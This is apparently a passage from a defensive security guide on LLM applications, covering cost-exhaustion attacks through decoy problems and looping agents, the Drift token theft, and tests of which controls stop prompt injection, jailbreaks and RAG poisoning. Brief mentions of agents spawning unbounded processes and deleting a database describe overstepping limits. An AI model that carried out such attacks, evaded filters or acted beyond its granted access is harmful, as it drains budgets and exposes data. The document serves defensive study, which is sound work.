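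LiteLLM had already released the fix when it published its advisory at 21:14 UTC on 20 April. Clark's company recorded the first attack more than five days later, at 04:24 on 26 April. A team that waited three days after the release to install the fix would have had it before that attack, but a seven-day wait would have been too long unless the fix came out before 04:24 on 19 April.

Many teams would have had less time than this suggests. The advisory did not reach GitHub's global database, which feeds many automatic alerts, until 24 April, 36 hours before the attack. A team that began a three-day wait when it received the alert would have updated too late. Security fixes should therefore skip the wait. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, exempt security fixes by default.

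Waiting also depends on someone else checking new releases. If every LiteLLM user had waited three days, no laptop would have crashed on the first morning. Researchers who scan packages without installing them could still have found the malware, and PyPI credits trusted reporters with triggering the automatic quarantine of telnyx. But researchers may take longer to find malware that causes no crash, so a team that handles sensitive data should also use hash locks and review what changed before each update.

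## Denial of service through inputs that are expensive to answer

An attacker can run up a company's AI bill without getting into its systems. A few expensive requests can be enough, because a company that rents its model usually pays for every token.

### Decoy problems in retrieved text

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before it answers. The supplier often hides this text from the user but charges for it as output. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can make a model write much more of it by placing a decoy problem in a web page or document that the application retrieves. The model works through the decoy and then answers the user's question as usual, so the main signs of the attack are a higher bill and a slower response.

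Problems that people find easy can take models more reasoning tokens than problems people find hard. Averaged over three models, a simple Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models keep exploring and backtracking only when they can check their own steps, so they chose decoys with many small, checkable steps.

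They tested one general decoy on nine models. They used 100 questions from each of two factual datasets, FreshQA and SQuAD, and 150 from MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories. The table shows average reasoning tokens per question for six of the models.

| Model | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attacked | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 (13×) | 160 | 7,440 (46×) |
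| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 (13×) | 160 | 6,120 (39×) |
| o3-mini | 560 | 2,180 (4×) | 140 | 4,900 (35×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 (6×) | 150 | 2,940 (20×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 (6×) | 220 | 4,450 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 (5×) | 140 | 2,870 (20×) |

o1 used about 7,000 extra tokens in both the 46-fold and the 13-fold increase. The same decoy produces a larger ratio on SQuAD because its questions come with short passages and need little reasoning. For a budget, the number of extra tokens matters more than the multiplier. On MuSR, the increase ranged from less than double on some tasks for DeepSeek-R1 to 12-fold on one task for o4-mini.

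Accuracy mostly changed by a few percentage points. For example, GPT-5's fell from 84% to 80% on FreshQA, and o1's rose from 91% to 95%. The answers almost never mentioned the decoy.

Three commercial or open guardrails, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, flagged none of the attacks. Kumar and colleagues also had a model filter or paraphrase the retrieved text before the main model read it. They tested this on MuSR against a general decoy and one written to fit the surrounding document. The main model normally got 60% of MuSR answers right.

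| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens, compared with normal | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | General | 6× | 0% |
| Filtering | Fitted to the document | 0.8× | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 0.5× | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted to the document | 1.5× | 40% |

They call these defences largely ineffective, which understates the effect of paraphrasing, since it removed most of the extra reasoning. However, paraphrasing also made answers worse, and it adds a model call to every request. The percentages are rough. Accuracy under the undefended attack was 100%, higher than without an attack, which suggests a very small sample.

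Lowering the model's reasoning effort helped somewhat. Under attack, o1 used 4,940 reasoning tokens at low effort and 10,180 at high effort. A team can change this setting in minutes, though answers to hard questions may get worse.

Newer models are no more resistant. In a later revision of the experiment, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues also say the price per token rose more than 16-fold between the two models, but they seem to be comparing an input price with an output price.

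### Agents that do not stop

An attacker can use a decoy to make one answer expensive, or get an agent to make too many calls. Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach in *OverServe* on agents running Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two other models. The attacker is a customer who pays an online service a flat subscription and can connect their own tools. In one example, the customer asks the agent to create a chat channel and to confirm, before finishing, that the staff directory has synchronised. The customer's tool truthfully reports whether it has. If other people keep updating the directory, the tool keeps returning "pending", and the agent keeps checking long after it has created the channel.

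In one test, the number of tool calls rose from five to 200 in all three runs and stopped there only because the agent had reached its step limit. The largest increase in any test was almost 94-fold. The agents still completed every original task, and neither the tool nor the request looked malicious when reviewed separately. The tests used selected tasks and a simulated status service, so the results show what an attacker can achieve after some searching, not the resources a typical request would use. The attack requires a service that accepts customers' tools.

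Forty times as many calls can cost more than forty times as much, because many agents send the whole history back to the model at each step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input for *N* calls, where *P* is the length of the first prompt and *T* the length of each tool reply:

```
total input tokens = N × P + N × (N − 1) / 2 × T
```

If *P* and *T* are both 1,000 tokens, ten calls use 55,000 input tokens and twenty use 210,000, nearly four times as many.

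Zhang and colleagues had a malicious tool return padded results and prompt the agent to continue. Sessions under attack cost up to $3.40, while the most expensive normal session cost $0.025. These dollar figures are more informative than the 14,293-fold increase in input they also report, which compares a whole session with its first call, where the request was only 2 to 10 tokens. However, most of the models were old. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports another test, with emulated tools, in which chains of tool calls increased the cost per query 658-fold.

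Agents also overspend without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from public reports about 21 software frameworks, including retry loops that ran up large bills before anyone noticed. The collection shows that the problem recurs, but not how common it is. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that, when given harmless requests, agents with access to e-mail and files readily started background processes with no stopping condition.

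### What one attacker can cost in a day

Suppose an assistant runs on Claude Fable 5, which has a list price of $50 per million output tokens, according to Kumar and colleagues. We assume an ordinary question uses 500 reasoning tokens, in line with the FreshQA results, plus 100 for the answer. A question that retrieves the decoy uses the measured 3,900 reasoning tokens plus the same 100. The application allows each user ten requests a minute, and one user sends that many all day.

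| | Ordinary questions | Questions that retrieve the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per request | 600 | 4,000 |
| Output cost per request | $0.03 | $0.20 |
| Requests in 24 hours | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Output cost per day | $432 | $2,880 |

The decoy adds $2,448 a day for one account, and the attacker pays nothing extra if the service is free or has a flat fee. Input tokens add cost to both columns but hardly affect the difference, because the decoy in the experiment was only about 340 tokens long.

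The request limit works as designed but does not control the cost. To keep the attacked account at $432 a day, the team would have to allow only 1.5 requests a minute, which would frustrate ordinary users. The attacker does not need an account if the decoy is on a page that many people ask about. If 5,000 employees each ask four questions about such a page every day, their normal use adds $3,400 to the daily cost.

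This reasoning underlies OWASP's new description of unbounded consumption, which rose from tenth to sixth place. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* reports that the 2025 entry already covered "denial of wallet", meaning attacks on the victim's budget. The 2026 entry focuses mainly on cost asymmetry. Invicti quotes its warning about "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost" to the attacker, and notes that OWASP now asks for controls that count tokens as well as requests. Availability still matters, especially for a company that runs a model on its own hardware. Such a company doesn't pay per token, but a long answer keeps its hardware busy while other users wait.

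### Stolen access to a model account

An attacker can also use the victim's account directly. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia over misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which companies rent OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' publicly exposed credentials, changed what the services would do, and resold access along with instructions for making prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

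The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its amended civil complaint, Microsoft (2025) alleges that they combined stolen credentials with custom software. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* specifies that the allegedly stolen credentials were API keys, the codes that identify the account a program is using.

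Microsoft's announcement focuses on the images and gives no figure for customers' losses. It reproduces an e-mail to Microsoft's lawyers claiming that one resale service had more than 3,500 users and that the group might be stealing millions. This is weak evidence because several such messages came from suspected members trying to blame each other.

Someone with a stolen key can send requests straight to the model's supplier, bypassing the application's limits on each user. The malicious LiteLLM releases searched developers' machines for this kind of key. The owner has to revoke the key, and until then only a limit at the supplier can contain the bill.

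### Spending caps and smaller budgets

The times are estimates for a small team that rents its model.

| Control | Time | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spending cap at the supplier | Minutes if the supplier offers one | The total bill, including use of stolen keys | An outage when the money runs out |
| Limit on steps, recursion and tool calls | Hours | Loops and agents that start more agents | One very long answer; interrupted long tasks |
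| Alerts on unusual spending | Hours, then tuning | The time before somebody notices | Everything spent until somebody acts |
| Token budget per user and per task | Days | What one account or task can use | Attackers with many accounts; decoys that many users retrieve |
| Caching | Days to weeks | The cost of repeated questions and repeated context | New questions; outdated answers |

The hard cap is the fastest mitigation. Some settings that look like caps only send a warning, so the team should set a one-dollar cap on a test account and check that requests stop. A cap may also take effect too late. Khan found that when several agents checked a shared budget at the same time without a lock, they overspent in all 30 runs, because each could spend money that another had already counted on. When a lock made the agents check one at a time, none of the 30 runs overspent.

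A spending cap on its own limits the company's loss but lets an attacker cause an outage without flooding the system. In the example above, the attack costs the company $2 a minute. If the company caps spending at $1,000 a day, an attack that starts at midnight uses up the money by 8:20 in the morning, or sooner if anyone else is using the assistant. The assistant then stops working for every employee until the next day.

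A separate budget for each user keeps the service available to most people. Suppose each user may use 100,000 output tokens a day, worth $5. That pays for about 166 ordinary questions but only 25 with the decoy, so the attacker's account reaches its limit after two and a half minutes. An attacker would need 200 such accounts to exhaust the company's $1,000. If the decoy is on a popular page, however, every employee who asks about that page reaches the limit early. The team can find the page by recording each request's cost and the documents it retrieved.

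If each application has its own key and its own spending cap at the supplier, a thief with one key can stop only that application. Zhang and colleagues recommend layered spending limits, in which the supplier limits the account, the company divides the budget among applications and workflows, and users may lower their own limits but not raise them.

Budgets for single tasks are harder to set because legitimate tasks vary in length. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate tasks with a fixed cap of $0.10 each, and it completed 13. When ordinary code released up to $0.16 per task as the agent reached verified milestones, it completed 22. This supports tying budgets to progress, but the agent could also spend more per task. A fixed cap of $0.16 might have done nearly as well on these tasks, though it would also have let an attacker spend the extra money.

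Limits on steps have the same problem. In another of their tests, a limit of five consecutive rounds of tool use interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. A team should check how many steps its longest normal tasks take and set the limit somewhat higher. In the OverServe case where the agent made 200 calls instead of the normal five, a limit of 20 would have stopped it at four times the normal number.

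Limits on answer length need a separate test. Khan warns that on some models they do not cover hidden reasoning, while Kumar and colleagues note that reasoning can use up the limit and leave the customer paying for an empty answer. The team can find out which applies by setting a low limit, asking a hard question and comparing the answer with the number of tokens billed.

Caching saves money when somebody repeats a question, but it is a weak defence because an attacker can change the wording each time. Shortening an agent's history is more useful against padded tool replies. When Zhang and colleagues replaced old replies with short factual summaries, the agent completed 10 or 11 of 12 tasks that needed earlier results, depending on the model. When they deleted the replies instead, it completed only two.

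## Zero-trust failure in the theft of Drift access tokens

In August 2025 an attacker used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy customer records from other companies' accounts. The systems holding the records accepted the requests because each carried a valid token, which makes this a zero-trust failure. A spending cap can limit the bill when somebody steals a company's model key, but it does not protect data that a stolen credential can open.

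### What zero trust requires

Older corporate networks checked users at the perimeter and trusted everyone inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), by Rose, Borchert and colleagues at NIST, compares the inside of such a network to an airport terminal, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone near the gates is then trusted. Anyone who slips past the checkpoint can go wherever the other passengers can.

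Under zero trust, designers assume an attacker is already inside the network. They put a checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, such as a database, and a request's origin does not count in its favour. At the checkpoint, a policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection. The decision depends on who is asking, whether they need the resource, and circumstances such as the time, the state of the device and the requester's past behaviour.

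Suppose the travel-expenses assistant asks the ledger for a claim on behalf of an employee called Ana.

| Check | Ana's request | A thief using the assistant's token |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Valid token, plus a signature from a key that only the assistant holds | Valid token, no signature |
| Need | One claim, which Ana filed | Every employee's claims |
| Context | The assistant's own server, during a chat with Ana | An unknown address, with no chat under way |

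A ledger that looks only at the token allows both requests. Any one of the three checks would stop the thief.

Rose and colleagues warn against assuming that every later request is valid because somebody logged in once. They define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but one of their seven tenets is a little looser, granting access for a session and accepting a check made "sometime recently". That may be enough for a person who opens ten records in a morning, but an agent can make hundreds of calls in one session, so a single check at the start covers much more activity.

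### How the tokens gave access to Salesforce

Drift is a chatbot, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, that companies use to chat with visitors to their websites. Many of these companies connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients, sales and support cases.

Such connections use OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. An administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce gives Drift an access token, a string that Drift's server attaches to each request. Access tokens usually expire, so Drift also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without another approval. Attackers breached Salesloft and stole both kinds of token, as The Hacker News (2025) reports.

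Most of the dates below come from Google's threat-intelligence report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The date of Salesloft's confirmation comes from the security company Field Effect.

| August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Earliest known use of the stolen tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 9 | The attacker reads e-mail in a few Google Workspace accounts through a related product, Drift Email |
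| 18 | Latest known use against Salesforce customers |
| 19 | Salesloft confirms the breach |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active tokens |
| 28 | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens and announces that it has revoked them |

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* gives no exact figure.

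The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce account, and later ran a query for up to 10,000 cases. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker then searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. They think these credentials were the main goal. People paste passwords into support tickets, so a token for one service could give access to several others.

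The attacker deleted the query jobs afterwards, but this did not affect the logs, so customers could still look up what the Drift connection had done.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that this was wrong and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

### What the theft shows about language models

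Google's account describes ordinary database queries made with valid tokens, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. Google does not report that an AI agent carried out the attacks or that anyone manipulated one, though CyberScoop's headline could give that impression by linking the attacks to a "third-party AI agent".

The theft shows how much access the supplier of an AI product can accumulate. An assistant becomes more useful with each system it can read, so customers have a reason to connect several, and the supplier ends up holding tokens for all of them. The theft is not evidence of how often models follow malicious text or agents misbehave.

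A team could also record the breach as a supply-chain compromise, since the tokens leaked from a supplier. The zero-trust row is more useful to Drift's customers because they could limit what Salesloft's tokens were able to do but could not secure its systems.

### Three assumptions that carry over to agents

Agents often hold the same kind of token. The Model Context Protocol, which many tool servers follow, authorises agents mainly through OAuth, according to the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). An agent can use an employee's identity or its own service account, and the assumptions that failed with Drift cause different problems in each case.

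| Assumption | Drift | Agent with an employee's identity | Agent with a service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old approval is still good | Stolen tokens worked for days | A key left in a log works for whoever finds it | Nobody logs in, so nobody notices that a key is years old |
| An approved program needs all the access it has | The tokens opened cases, accounts, users and sales | The agent gets every right the employee has | One account collects the rights needed for all its users |
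| Whoever holds the token is the approved program | Requests came from unrelated addresses | The log names the employee, even if the agent or a thief acted | The log names the agent but not the person it acted for |

The attacker's refresh tokens could keep producing new access tokens until somebody revoked them. Agents add another risk because they can find and use credentials that people have left accessible, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) asks developers to build on established identity practice. For short-lived agents, the post favours equally short-lived credentials that cover only what the agent needs, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

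**Broad scopes.** A scope is the part of a system that a token can access. A website chat may need to look up a visitor's company, but unless the customer uses it for support, it has little need for access to thousands of support cases. Narrow scopes are harder to set for agents, because people give them tasks whose steps can't be listed in advance. Booth and colleagues leave this question open. A practical answer is to start with the few rights that common tasks need, log every refusal, and add a right when a legitimate task fails without it.

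No one checked whether the requests came from Drift's own servers. Google's report lists 20 internet addresses that the attacker used. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and the other two belonged to cloud companies. One of the attacker's scripts also sent the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" with its requests. A check could have used both the addresses and the label to spot the attacker, since Drift's servers would have had little reason to send requests through Tor.

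Giving each agent its own identity solves only part of the problem. If the ledger checks only the expenses assistant's rights, Ana's colleague Ben can use the assistant to read her claims. Security engineers call the assistant a confused deputy because it uses its wide rights for someone who lacks them. To prevent this, the ledger has to receive both identities and allow only actions that the assistant and Ben are each permitted to take.

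NIST takes a similar position in its latest work, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post of 27 October that sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets require that each agent has a distinct identity that people can trace to whoever launched it, that its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and that it cannot alter the record of its actions. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST admits that current standards and technology do not yet meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide. A team can already give each agent a separate, revocable token, but is unlikely to find one product that covers all ten tenets.

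The German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, published a joint paper on zero-trust design for LLM-based systems in August 2025. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) gives the date as the 12th, when the Drift theft was still going on. Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* lists the paper's six principles: authentication and authorisation, limits on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. ANSSI's page of the same title (2026) highlights restricted access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions.

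Authentication, authorisation and monitoring are the principles most relevant to Drift. Filtering the chat agent's input or sandboxing it would not have stopped an attacker who used its stolen token to access Salesforce directly. Input filtering and sandboxing matter much more for an agent that reads outside text, because requests triggered by an injected instruction come from the right server with the right token.

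### From revocation to separate authorisation

A small team that administers its own integrations might need roughly these times.

| Control | Time | Effect on a theft like Drift's | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke tokens | Minutes with a list of integrations, otherwise hours or days | Ends access once somebody knows of the theft | Data already taken; passwords inside that data |
| Restrict the addresses that may use a token | Hours, if the platform allows it and the caller has fixed addresses | Refuses requests from Tor and unknown servers | An attacker working from the supplier's own servers |
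| Narrow scopes | Hours to days, including a new approval | Reduces what the attacker can read | Everything still in scope |
| Shorten lifetimes | Hours for a setting, days if software must change | Limits how long a stolen token works | Fast theft; stolen refresh tokens |
| Authorise each action separately | Weeks or months | Refuses bulk exports that no task needs | Harmful requests that the rules allow |

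Revoking the tokens is the fastest mitigation, but it depends on detecting the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens one day after Salesloft confirmed the breach and 12 days after the first known theft, so detection took most of that time. A team can also revoke tokens before any theft. Connections that nobody has used for months are good candidates, because removing them takes minutes and disrupts nothing.

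For connections the company still needs, the quickest preventive step is usually to limit the IP addresses from which a token can be used. The administrator asks the supplier which addresses its servers use and sets the platform to refuse the token from any others. To test the limit, someone can send a harmless request with a test token from a phone's internet connection before and after the change. Some suppliers' addresses change, which makes the limit impractical.

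A stronger check ties the token to a cryptographic key. With a standard called DPoP, the program signs each request with a private key, and the receiving system verifies the signature before it accepts the token. @IT mentions DPoP among the methods NIST discusses for making stolen tokens harder to reuse. DPoP fails if the thief takes the private key too, so the key should be stored outside the database that holds the tokens. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised broader guidelines on protecting tokens.

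An address limit only controls incoming requests, so a team also has to test the network isolation that controls what an agent can reach. In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems although their operators had assumed the agents were isolated, a problem Parnes (2026) discusses in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The simplest test is to run a program on the agent's machine that tries to contact an outside server the team controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes voluntary guidance for AI developers, which includes confirming containment before agents resume work after an incident.

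Shortening token lifetimes helps less than it appears to. If every token expired after a week, one stolen at a random moment would still work for three and a half days on average. An attacker who can request 10,000 cases in one query needs far less time. A one-hour limit is more useful, but only if the attacker cannot renew the token. Systems can issue single-use refresh tokens and replace each one when it is used. If the attacker and the legitimate program both try the same refresh token, the system detects the second attempt and can cancel the whole connection.

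Authorising each action separately is the durable fix. An ordinary scope might let the assistant read all claims. Under Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that NIST's August post also mentions, the assistant can ask for something much narrower:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "expense_claim",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "claim-4711"
}]
```

A thief who steals the resulting token can read only one claim. The drawback is that every action requires an extra decision, and the agent stops working if the service that makes those decisions goes down. Ordinary code should make the decisions, since asking a person each time would lead to the careless approvals described earlier. @IT reports that NIST mentions approving in advance a "flight plan" that sets the range of actions an agent may take.

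These rules would still allow some attacks. If the assistant follows an instruction in a hotel's invoice to read Ana's claim while Ana is using the assistant, the request passes every check in the first table. The assistant therefore also needs limits on where it can send data.

### What revocation breaks

Revoking a token blocks the legitimate program as well as the thief. After 20 August, Drift could no longer read or update its customers' Salesforce records. A company that relied on it to pass new sales enquiries to staff would have had to copy them by hand. Salesforce then disabled every integration with Salesloft's products, Field Effect reports, so customers could lose functions unrelated to the chat agent. Google also switched off the link between Drift and Workspace while it investigated.

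Restoring service takes longer than stopping it because an administrator has to approve the connection again, ideally with narrower scopes, and find out which jobs failed in the meantime. If several agents share one token, revoking it stops all of them, which is a practical reason to give each agent its own. An agent that runs on an employee's authorisation can also stop without warning when she leaves and the company closes her account.

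Revoking a refresh token may not immediately disable the access tokens issued from it. Some access tokens carry their own expiry date and signature, and the receiving system accepts them without checking with the issuer, so they can keep working until they expire. A team that needs to cut off access immediately also has to block the program at the receiving system.

The attacker also keeps any passwords in the stolen records after the tokens are revoked. Larsen and colleagues advise searching the connected systems for such secrets and replacing them. For example, Amazon's long-term key identifiers begin with "AKIA", so a text search finds many of them. A team can run the same search on its support cases before any breach and delete what it finds.

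It helps to know these consequences beforehand. The team can list which business process depends on each token, name someone who may revoke it without further approval, and then revoke one as a test at a quiet time. If the website chat stops passing on enquiries, staff can switch to an e-mail form, and the team learns how long the switch takes.

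## An experiment on which control closes which class

Many security tests give one overall score, which can show that a set of defences works but not which defence stopped which attack. A team can test a single control by changing one thing and watching what happens. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) did this with four small test servers.

### Four servers and seventeen probes

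The servers imitated an LLM application but contained no language model. The first had no defences. It echoed prompts, revealed its system instructions and the secrets planted in it, and showed its list of tools to anyone. The second added only a phrase filter, with eight patterns for well-known attack wordings. The third added only usage limits: a cap on answer length, a single permitted model, and at most five requests a second from each internet address. The fourth had the filter and the usage limits, plus a login for the tool list and a scrubber that removed credentials and personal data from prompts and answers.

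An automated scanner attacked each server with 17 probes, which Maiorano chose before the first run so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results. Six were jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. OWASP counts jailbreaks as prompt injection. The scanner sent some probes to several addresses on a server, so one probe could produce several findings.

| OWASP category, 2025 | Probes | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | Everything |
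|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (jailbreaks) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total findings | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

All ten repetitions gave the same counts because the imitation servers answer the same way every time, so the repetitions are little evidence of how a real application would behave. The filter and the usage limits were on separate servers, so the fall in the total from 25 to 6 doesn't measure the effect of adding usage limits to a filter.

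Only the full set closed excessive agency. The probes checked whether an outsider could see the tools without logging in, and only the fourth server required a login, so the login is almost certainly the reason, though Maiorano did not test it alone. The probes also cover a narrow part of the class, so a server could pass all three and still let its agent delete a production database. In the nine-row matrix, an open tool list is closer to a zero-trust break than to excessive agency.

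### Why usage limits seemed to stop jailbreaks

The scanner found no jailbreaks or prompt leakage on the server with usage limits, although that server had no control that could recognise either. The scanner sent all its probes from one address in quick succession, and one probe alone made ten requests within a second. The server rejected requests beyond five a second with error 429, "too many requests", regardless of their content. A jailbreak among the rejected requests got no reply from the model, so the scanner recorded no weakness.

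The zero for sensitive information disclosure has the same cause. Maiorano explains that the rate limit interrupted those probes before the secret came out, but still credits usage limits with closing the category. The limits didn't close it, because an attacker who waited a second between requests would have received the secret. Without the interruptions, this server would presumably have had the same 24 findings for jailbreaks, disclosure and prompt leakage as the undefended one, for a total of 30 instead of 6.

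A usage limit would never apply to an attack like EchoLeak, which needs only one e-mail. A team filling in its mitigation column could easily miss this, because the table seems to show that usage limits, which take hours to set up, remove four of the five categories. The team might enter "rate limit" as the fastest mitigation for prompt injection and postpone restricting where its assistant can send data. Maiorano also points out that if the team later raises the limit for a heavy user, it may reopen a leak that the limit had concealed.

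The fourth server had the same rate limit, so its zero for disclosure is not evidence that the scrubber works.

### Rewording the attacks

For a second test, Maiorano collected 60 attack prompts in the same five categories and told Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword each one five times, keeping the attack's aim but avoiding its trigger words. The table gives the results for the server with only the phrase filter.

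| Category | Original prompts blocked | Reworded prompts blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | Down 15 points |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | Down 25 points |
| The other three categories | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 | None |

The original block rates are more worrying than the drops. The filter had stopped every jailbreak in the first test, where several of its patterns matched the tricks in the probes, but it missed 16 of these 20 even before rewording. The 25-point drop reflects only two blocked prompts. The rewording was also bound to lower the block rates, because it removed the trigger words the filter looks for. The test is still fair, because an attacker would do the same.

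The rate limit also distorted this test at first. The server with usage limits appeared to block at least 98% of the prompts, but when Maiorano put 300 milliseconds between requests, it blocked none, original or reworded. The paper describes usage limits as resistant to rewording, but this result can't show that, because rewording can't lower a block rate that is already 0%. A cap on answer length probably does resist rewording, since it doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but this test didn't measure that.

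Maiorano also put the real Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the fourth server's defences and got exactly the same block rates as with the filter alone. Maiorano concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable in this setup. The scoring may explain the result. The test counted a block only if the reply contained the filter's stock refusal or the server returned an error code for a forbidden or excessive request. If Gemini refused in its own words, the test could have counted the attack as unblocked.

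Maiorano ran the experiment alone, on imitation servers and with only 17 probes. It didn't cover supply chain, poisoning, improper output handling, vector weaknesses or misinformation, and no probe hid an instruction in a retrieved document. Maiorano has published the servers, probes and results but not the scanner. The method is worth reusing, but a team shouldn't copy the zeros into its own matrix.

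### Larger tests of single controls

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They put three secrets in the system instructions of a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters off. A second system wrote ten attacks per round and used the replies to improve the next ones. They scored leaks from 0 to 1, with each secret adding 0.3. The table shows when each control, used alone, first let through a leak of 0.9 or more.

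| Control used alone | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Input filter with fixed patterns and a classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the system instructions | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter that blocks text from the system instructions | None in 500 rounds |

Deep and colleagues found no leaks through the output filter in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. However, the filter and the scoring both looked for exact text, so both could have missed a secret that was encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

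Short tests made the weaker controls look effective. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the leak rate was 0.4% and the worst score was 0.05 after 25 rounds, but the worst score had reached 0.95 by round 277.

Deep and colleagues also combined all the controls and then removed only the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 caused some leakage, but the worst score was 0.1, too low to include a whole secret. The remaining controls had each failed alone, yet together they protected all three secrets in that run. The output filter looks indispensable when tested alone but much less important when removed from the full set. A team needs both tests to see whether a control works and whether other controls already provide the same protection.

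Controls can overlap or reinforce each other. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports that three layers together cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, 27.3 points better than the best single-layer alternative.

Maiorano left out poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested three layers of defence against it in all eight combinations, using 150 questions about UK building rules. Every combination that checked generated answers against their sources achieved its low attack rate by refusing 69 to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean documents fell by up to 74 points. Excluding documents that were not on an approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the configuration used. The layers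 interacted so strongly that the paper does not attribute a separate effect to each one.

### Switching one control at a time

Suppose the team behind the travel-expenses assistant wants to compare an input filter, a rate limit, a restriction on the e-mail tool and a check at the ledger. It first copies the application, using invented employees and bank details. It then writes 40 attacks and 40 ordinary questions and finalizes both sets before the first run. The attacks should include malicious invoices as well as typed prompts.

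With four controls, ten runs are enough for a first comparison: one with no controls, four with a single control each, four with a single control removed, and one with all four. Testing every combination would take 16 runs and would also show how pairs of controls interact. With five controls, the shorter plan takes 12 runs and the full one takes 32, so the shorter plan saves more runs as controls are added.

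The team should send ordinary attacks well below the rate limit and start a new session for each one. It can test the rate limit separately with a burst of harmless requests.

**Reworded inputs.** A model can reword each attack five times, but a person should check that each rewording keeps the original aim. Maiorano checked only 15 of 300. Ten runs of the originals, rewordings and ordinary questions take 2,800 requests, or just under four hours at five seconds each.

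The scoring should depend on whether harm occurred, because a polite refusal and a successful theft can appear in the same answer.

| What happens | What to record |
|---|---|
| Invented bank details reach a test mailbox outside the company | The attack succeeded |
| The assistant does its normal task and the details stay inside | The attack failed |
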